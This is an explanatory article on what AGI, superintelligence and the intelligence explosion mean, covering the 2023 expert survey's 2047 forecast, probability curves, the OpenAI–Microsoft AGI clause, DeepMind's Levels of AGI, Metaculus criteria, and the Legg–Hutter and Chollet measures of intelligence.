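# AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion: what the terms mean, and what the 2023 survey's 2047 forecast says

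## Background: narrow and general AI, and how forecasts are expressed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and which people set the standard. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Forecasts of advanced AI usually attach a year to one of these terms.

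A typical claim, "Experts expect AGI by 2047," attaches a term with several meanings to a forecast made in response to a different question. The forecast comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a point the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Journalists have since replaced that term with others. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* uses "human-level intelligence," which suggests a lower bar, since no human comes close to outdoing all workers at every task.

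On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That is about two decades earlier than the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047, but OpenAI and the surveyed researchers may not disagree. They were describing different achievements, and a 50 percent chance by 2047 leaves a good deal of room for earlier dates.

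### Narrow and general AI

A chess engine is the usual example of narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible sequences of moves, scored the positions they led to and played the move with the best prospects. Its successors play chess far better than any person but can do nothing else. A programmer would have to add new rules and a new way of scoring positions for one to play draughts. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also counts the software in self-driving cars as narrow AI, because it works only within its own domain.

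A current language-model agent is much more general. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system and a place to run code. The agent splits a goal into steps and carries them out, reading the result of each before starting the next. Shivam's *AI in 2026* contrasts this with an ordinary chatbot, which can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking after getting approval. The same sort of agent can find an error in a body of code, write a fix and run the tests.

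In late 2026, the models behind such agents include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a software engineering test, 89.3 percent on a test of operating a computer, and 74.2 percent on a set of very hard academic questions with tools allowed. A vendor's figures for its own product deserve some caution, but a single system obtained all three scores, and no chess engine could obtain any of them.

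Generality comes in degrees, and no system is completely general. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, calls the "general" in the term problematic because every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than at others. This is true of people too. It is easy to agree that the agent is more general than the chess engine, but whether it counts as AGI depends on how much generality a definition requires.

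### Tests, work, feasibility and adoption

Scores like Fable 5.2's come from tests, which differ from jobs. A test question normally comes with a full description of the problem and a way to mark the answer. An employee often has to work out what the problem is, get information from colleagues, notice that last week's plan has gone wrong, and live with the consequences for months. A system can be very good at tests and still poor at jobs, so someone who defines AGI by test scores may announce its arrival years before someone who defines it by jobs.

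OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of the company's business customers, provides some indirect evidence on the gap. It sorted the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by department (engineering, marketing and so on) and measured how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. It then compared those gains with how fast each department increased the share of its requests that went to the most advanced models. Across 19 departments the correlation was 0.34, which means that gains on the benchmark account for about 12 percent of the variation in the growth of use. With so few departments, this estimate is very uncertain. A standard 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. The number of requests is also a poor measure of work done well, so the study provides some evidence about which staff turn to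 a better model but little about how the model performs once they do.

A capability is feasible when somebody could build it, and adopted when people are using it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". In their questions about single tasks, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. They told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to.

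The date when machines can do a job and the date when they take it over can be far apart. Suppose that in 2035 a laboratory could build a robot surgeon that is better and cheaper than a human one. Regulators would still have to approve it, hospitals buy it, insurers cover it and patients consent to it, so human surgeons might do most operations until 2055. Adoption can also come first. Companies installed automated telephone menus long before any machine could deal with callers better than a clerk, because the menus were cheap. So the number of jobs that machines have taken over can understate or overstate what is feasible.

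In a looser sense, "feasible" means only that the laws of physics allow something. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) wrote of faster computer chips that a study of physical feasibility, even where demand exists, "will still not tell us when it will happen". The survey uses a much stricter sense, in which a laboratory could do the job within a year. It is doubtful that every respondent kept to this sense. In the preprint of the survey report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that some people may have read a question about automating occupations as one about adoption, despite the instruction.

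### Where the three terms come from

"Intelligence explosion" is the oldest of the three terms. The British statistician I. J. Good used it in his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The essay is sometimes cited as Good (1966), but Virginia Tech's catalogue record gives the volume, *Advances in Computers* 6, a 1965 copyright. According to Good's own note, which flyingpenguin quotes in *Good 1964*, the essay came from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he wrote a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. In the passage that organism.earth reprints in *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and inferred that it would design even better machines.

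The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and AGI would upset military planning far more than the Pentagon supposed. He defined AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such a system need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could take a person's place in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He also connected AGI with Good's idea, writing that AI at human level might take part in its own improvement and produce "an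 explosion of intelligence".

Others later came up with Gubrud's phrase independently. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says he did not love it, but the existing term, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Strong AI" also implied that a chess player as good as Deep Blue was "weak", which seemed odd. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007.

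In the same year as Gubrud's paper, Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect that is far more intelligent than even the most gifted people in almost every area, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. The definition appears in a version of his essay dated 10 December 1997, but the essay appeared in a journal only in 1998, so both years are cited.

### A forecast as a curve

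A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can still state her view precisely, by saying how likely it is to have happened by each future year. If T is the year in which the event occurs, her forecast is the function

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the event has occurred by the end of year t. Plotted against the years, F is a cumulative probability curve. It can rise or stay level but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. If she thinks the event may never happen, the curve levels off somewhere below 100 percent.

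Researchers who survey experts usually collect a few points on each person's probability curve. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes surveyors asking for the year by which the expert thinks a milestone has a 10 percent, 50 percent and 90 percent chance of being reached. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported their earlier survey of experts in this form in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median estimate was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90 percent by 2075.

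The following curve is invented. Take it as the view that one forecaster held at the end of 2025 about some technical milestone.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Added since the previous row | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| 2035 | 28% | 18 points | 3.6 points |
| 2040 | 41% | 13 points | 2.6 points |
| 2045 | 50% | 9 points | 1.8 points |
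| 2050 | 57% | 7 points | 1.4 points |
| 2060 | 68% | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| 2070 | 77% | 9 points | 0.9 points |
| 2090 | 90% | 13 points | 0.65 points |

Her 10 percent year is 2030, her 50 percent year is 2045 and her 90 percent year is 2090. The remaining 10 percent covers every year after 2090 and the possibility that the milestone never comes.

She thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2045 as by the end of that year. She is not predicting that it will come in 2045 itself, to which she gives a chance of less than 2 percent. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* misreports a forecast of this kind. According to the article, the 2023 survey "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". The survey's 50 percent year was 2047, and "at the latest" presents an even chance as a certainty.

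The most likely years in her forecast are 2031 to 2035, at about 3.6 percent per year, which makes each of them on average twice as likely as 2045, her 50 percent year. The 50 percent year (the median) comes later than the most likely year (the mode) because the curve is lopsided. Half of her probability falls in the twenty years up to 2045, and the other half is spread over a much longer period. The median and mode would coincide on a symmetrical curve with a single peak, but forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way because the event cannot come earlier than today and might take a century.

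Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading news coverage. In April 2025 a group of forecasters that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept the scenario centred on 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. When the group later published new forecasts, The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared the old modal year with the output of a new model run with median parameters. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, objects to the comparison and lists the earlier medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI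 moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and counting from 2027 instead makes the delay look about a year longer than it was.

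## AGI defined by the work a system can do

The standard in Kokotajlo and his colleagues' forecasting model is that a system must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace this standard to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and list it among eight definitions that forecasters and companies use for AGI or something close to it. A forecaster who required only the ability of a typical professional could give an earlier date from the same evidence.

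A system meets Greenblatt's standard if its results are good enough, however it produces them. Definitions based on performance differ over which people the system is compared with, which tasks count, whether the system's cost matters and how much it must do without supervision.

### Work that people do for pay

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He preferred to judge a machine by whether it could do people's jobs, rather than by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation, as Alan Turing had suggested. Nilsson would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

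The standard is acceptable work, so a machine can pass without being better than the people who now do the job. All paid jobs count, including physical ones. Nilsson set no limit on cost and did not specify a degree of autonomy, but a machine that needs constant supervision is hardly doing the job acceptably.

Nilsson hoped for general-purpose systems that could learn jobs as people do, rather than a special machine for each job. His measure does not distinguish between the two. A thousand machines that each do a different job would raise the fraction of jobs machines can do as much as one machine that had learned all thousand.

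The best-known definition based on work is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must be highly autonomous and do better than humans, not just match them. The definition sets no limit on cost, and "humans" could mean typical workers, experienced workers or the best in each occupation.

"Most" is also unclear. Sarma and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how much of the work counts as "most". Suppose an economy has 40 desk workers who earn $100,000 a year each and 60 manual workers who earn $50,000. The desk workers earn $4 million of the $7 million total, or 57 percent. A system that outperformed people only at desk work would outperform them at most work as measured by wages, but not as measured by number of workers.

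Small changes in wording can unintentionally change which systems count as AGI. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks, done as well as a human or better. This version excludes manual work and includes systems that only match humans, whereas OpenAI's Charter requires a system to outperform humans and doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks.

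### The agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what OpenAI meant by AGI. When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

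The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". On a literal reading, a lawyer program, an accountant program and a few hundred others could together satisfy the Charter, but the contract requires one system that can do all their work.

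OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune says Microsoft reportedly worried that it would announce this too early. A later agreement, from 2023, apparently made a premature announcement harder. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the company would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, though people often repeat the $100 billion figure as if it were the whole definition.

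The condition was that the systems could generate the money, not that OpenAI had already earned it, so somebody would have had to estimate future profits. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI. Its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so they might want outsiders to decide. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said on 27 February that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained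 the same, but they did not state the definition.

Two months later they changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both take this to be the end of the AGI clause, which is the natural reading for the payments. OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel there, so it is less clear what happened to Microsoft's research rights, which had also depended on the panel.

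### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for researchers who want to track progress and don't need the single moment of arrival that a contract does. The scale is based on six principles, as *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) notes. It should measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and treat the breadth of the system's abilities separately from their quality. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should measure what a system could do whether or not anyone has deployed it, use realistic tasks that people value, and mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

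The resulting table has six levels of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
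| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive language | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet; this level would be artificial superintelligence |

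"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. Most adults cannot play the piano, so a machine that could play a nursery rhyme would beat most adults but rank near the bottom among pianists. To be Competent at the piano, it would have to play as well as the median pianist.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the best language models of 2023 as Competent in the narrow column, for tasks such as short essays and simple coding, but only as Emerging in the general column. They thought that Competent AGI, which nobody had yet built, came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI. Whether a system "is AGI" on this scale depends on the level chosen, since ChatGPT already counted as Emerging AGI in 2023.

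Systems that are excellent at some things and mediocre at others don't fit neatly into either column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column between the two for "specialized generalists", which surpass human experts in at least one task and keep their general abilities. The paper proposes building such systems as a step from Emerging to Expert AGI.

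Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which also has six steps. At step 0, a lawyer drafting a contract works without AI. At step 1, the AI is a tool she uses for small chores such as checking spelling. At step 2, it is a consultant that summarises a long file when she asks. At step 3, it is a collaborator that drafts the contract with her as an equal partner. At step 4, it is an expert that leads the work while she gives guidance or handles particular parts. At step 5, it is an agent that produces the contract on its own.

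Better performance makes the higher steps on the autonomy scale possible, but nobody has to use them. A law firm might own a system that drafts better than 99 percent of lawyers and still use it only as a consultant, because a partner has to answer for the contract. The system would still be a Virtuoso at drafting. Sarma and colleagues list *Levels of AGI* under definitions that depend on pursuing goals autonomously. This fits badly, because a system's performance level does not depend on its step on the autonomy scale. The description better fits *How Far Are We From AGI*, which has a three-level scale with independence built into the top level, where a system can go on developing itself with no human involvement.

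Morris and colleagues gave precise percentiles for their 2023 levels, but they did not list the cognitive tasks to test or say what proportion of them a system must master. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers present the levels as a first step and propose a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. The taxonomy adds a way to decide what to measure, but it moves the focus from people's work to their mental abilities.

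### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. It eventually has to settle each question, and "most economically valuable work" would be hard to judge, so its two main questions about AGI list specific tests instead.

One question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI" system. A single system has to do four things:

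- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges could not tell from a person;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (if a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy);
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
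- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in a game. Otherwise, a company could qualify by bundling four separate programs.

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it text, images and audio. It must assemble a complicated scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. It must score at least 75 percent in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on a large set of multiple-choice exams in subjects such as law and medicine. It must also solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems, like those in job interviews,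 on the first attempt.

Metaculus's criteria don't refer to jobs or cost. The human standard varies by test. The SAT compares a system with school students, while the Turing test compares it with anyone who can hold a conversation. Sarma and colleagues say that the criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and that this narrower target probably makes Metaculus's forecasts earlier. A system could pass every test and still be poor at a job. A system that had replaced half the world's office workers would also fail Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI if its training data had included a few dozen SAT papers.

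### Three hard cases

When a system is strong in one respect and weak in another, whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition used. Imagine one system that does all desk work well but can do nothing physical, a second that equals human experts at everything but costs a hundred times as much as they do, and a third that does 95 percent of every job but cannot do any job completely.

| Definition | Desk work only | Equals experts at 100 times the cost | 95 percent of every job |
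|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Part of the way | Yes, as worded | No |
| OpenAI Charter | Yes by wages, perhaps not by number of workers | Only if "humans" means ordinary workers | Doubtful, because of "highly autonomous" |
| $100 billion profit condition | Possibly | Almost certainly not | Possibly |
| Levels of AGI, Competent or above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Probably | Yes, if it passes the tests | Depends on the missing 5 percent |
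| Metaculus, first general AI system | No | Yes, if it passes the tests | Depends on the missing 5 percent |

A system that can do desk work but no physical work qualifies under *Levels of AGI*, because Morris and colleagues deliberately left out physical tasks. It fails Metaculus's harder question, which requires assembling a model Ferrari. In the employment test, it gets credit for every job that involves no physical work, but there may be fewer of these than it seems. A doctor, for example, reads scans and writes letters but also examines patients.

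The expensive system is a problem mainly for people who want to use a definition to predict economic effects. If an expert charges $100 an hour, this machine costs $10,000 for the same work, and hardly anyone would use it. If its cost halved every year, it would take between six and seven years to match the expert's price, so a definition that requires a competitive price would date AGI more than six years later than one that ignores cost. Of the definitions discussed here, only the profit condition and the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence take price into account. The Charter requires a system to outperform humans, and it is unclear whether this one does, because a machine that equals experts outperforms the average worker but not the experts.

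The 95 percent system rates very differently depending on whether a definition counts tasks or jobs. Nilsson's fraction counts jobs, so the system scores zero unless employers would accept a twentieth of the work being left undone. Yet in the same article he wrote that human-level AI would mean automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", which this system could easily do. Its economic effect might also be enormous. If the missing 5 percent takes a person 5 percent of the working day, and switching between jobs takes no time, one worker could cover twenty jobs. The system would satisfy the Charter's "most" but struggle to count as "highly autonomous", because a person has to step in on every job. On the DeepMind scale, the need for help affects only the autonomy rating.

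### Whether economic value is a good measure

The main objection to defining AGI by valuable work is that the value of work changes when machines can do it. Suppose people in a small economy spend $60 on bookkeeping and $40 on nursing. A company builds a machine that outperforms humans at bookkeeping, so the machine does most of the economy's work by value. Competition then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90 percent. If people buy the same amount as before, they now spend $6 on it, or 13 percent of a total of $46. The machine no longer does most of the valuable work, although it is as good at bookkeeping as it was before.

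One remedy is to fix the list of work at a date such as 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter. The definition then stops changing, but it can become too easy to meet as the list goes out of date. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines such as combine harvesters now do most of that work, but nobody thinks these machines make up an AGI. The requirement of high autonomy would exclude today's harvesters, but not a fleet of narrow farm robots that needed no drivers.

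Profit is an even worse guide to ability. A chatbot that made a profit of $100 a year from each of 100 million customers would earn $100 billion in ten years, whether or not it could do anybody's job. If three companies built equally capable systems in the same month, competition might leave none of them with much profit. The negotiators may never have meant the $100 billion as a measure of intelligence. It matches what the early investors were owed, so it would have worked well enough as a guarantee that they were paid before OpenAI could withdraw its technology.

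Looking after one's own children is hard and useful, but it is unpaid, so it falls outside Nilsson's test and arguably outside the Charter's definition too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises definitions of AGI that are presented as neutral, and counts *Levels of AGI* among those that at least start out that way. The criticism applies more strongly to the Charter. Any list of tasks involves a judgement about what matters, and the Charter bases most of that judgement on market value.

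The best reply is that people can observe performance. A panel can watch a system draft contracts for a month and compare the results with those of lawyers, but it could argue indefinitely about whether the system understands contract law. Companies that tie payments to AGI need a criterion that a third party can check. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the unclear trigger in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement made a dispute almost inevitable, given the sums involved.

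This is a good argument for testing performance but a weaker one for the Charter's wording, which gives a panel no list of work, reference group or pass mark. OpenAI and Microsoft used that wording in 2019, reportedly added a sum of money in 2023, brought in outside judges in 2025 and based the payments on calendar dates in 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier objected to companies claiming AGI milestones for themselves. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since said that they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they plan to define what that means when the time comes.

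## AGI defined by mental abilities and learning

Two systems that draft contracts equally well get the same rating under a definition based on performance, even if one learned the job in a week and the other needed ten million sample contracts. The difference would matter if the law changed, because the fast learner could catch up in another week. Some researchers therefore define intelligence instead by the ability to learn, or by a set of mental abilities like those psychologists measure in people.

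### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most general definition of this sort. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter condensed many existing definitions into one. They wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this definition into a formula.

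An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because many agents don't understand language and so can't be told the goal. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. The agent starts without knowing the rules and has to learn which actions lead to rewards.

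Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce, including any element of chance, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
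- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

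Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would give an infinite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

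Suppose there are only two environments. One is a switching game, adapted from an example in the paper, that rewards the player for doing the opposite of what it did last time. It takes 3 bits to describe. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) There are also two agents. One is a chess program that can do nothing else, and the other is a learner that soon masters the switching game but plays chess poorly.

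| Agent | Reward in switching game (weight 1/8) | Reward in chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 |

The learner scores about 115 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. It would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it can learn at least some of the regularities in a vast number of other environments, where Deep Blue would be helpless.

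These scores depend on the reference machine. On a computer with chess built in, describing chess might take only 2 bits and describing the switching game 6. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.04, which reverses the ranking. Any reference machine can simulate any other using an extra program of fixed length, so changing machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But in the toy case, a change of 8 bits was enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they acknowledged that they had no elegant solution.

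Nobody can compute the score exactly, even after choosing a machine. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Legg and Hutter regard their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating it by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time.

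The weights are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the formula to decide what counts as AGI. If the shortest description of tax law took 1,000 bits, perfect mastery of tax law would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, which is less than one part in 10^300. The reply is that an agent that learns well in simple environments will probably learn well in complicated ones too, but the formula does not guarantee this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. One can accept the razor as advice for guessing the next number in a series and still doubt that simple environments should get most of the weight.

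The scale also has no point at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score on it, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. They suggested that some learning algorithms might not score far below people. Nobody can calculate the score for a machine or a person, so a forecaster can't predict when a machine will reach a given level.

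### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring AI against people, on tasks that people can learn. He argued that a universal scale was the wrong goal because human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route that visits each of a handful of dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

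His main complaint was that researchers usually measured progress by testing a system's skill at a task, such as Go or a video game. Skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce it by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. It is much better evidence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it.

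Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table that lists millions of situations from a video game and a good move for each. In a new situation, a program finds the most similar one in the table and plays the move beside it. Adding enough entries could make the program play extremely well, but it would not make it any better at learning, and the program would be useless at another game.

Real systems had shown similar weaknesses. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

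Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Leaving out some detail, his formula averages the following quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Value is how much people care about the task. Priors are the share of a solution that the system had before it started learning, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that was in neither the starting system nor the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If that program would also pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

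Suppose two systems learn the same card game to the same standard. For both, value times skill is 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner has to see the same useful information several times before absorbing it, so its experience is 0.8 and it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The quick learner is twice as intelligent by this measure, even though both play equally well.

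Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do with complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either. His formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Legg and Hutter would also question part of its purpose, because they thought it wrong to judge intelligence by the resources it uses, although their score does reward quick learning from data. In their view, a rat that could solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

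*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet had not claimed more than this. He wrote that many definitions might be valid and that his was meant to give researchers a goal to work toward.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains a red obstacle and the start of a diagonal line, and in the second grid the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The test-taker has to work out this rule from the pairs and apply it to a new first grid to produce the second. They have three attempts to get every square right.

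Several features of ARC make it hard to raise a system's score just by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world and rely only on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from very early in life. It includes the understanding that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, as well as a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry.

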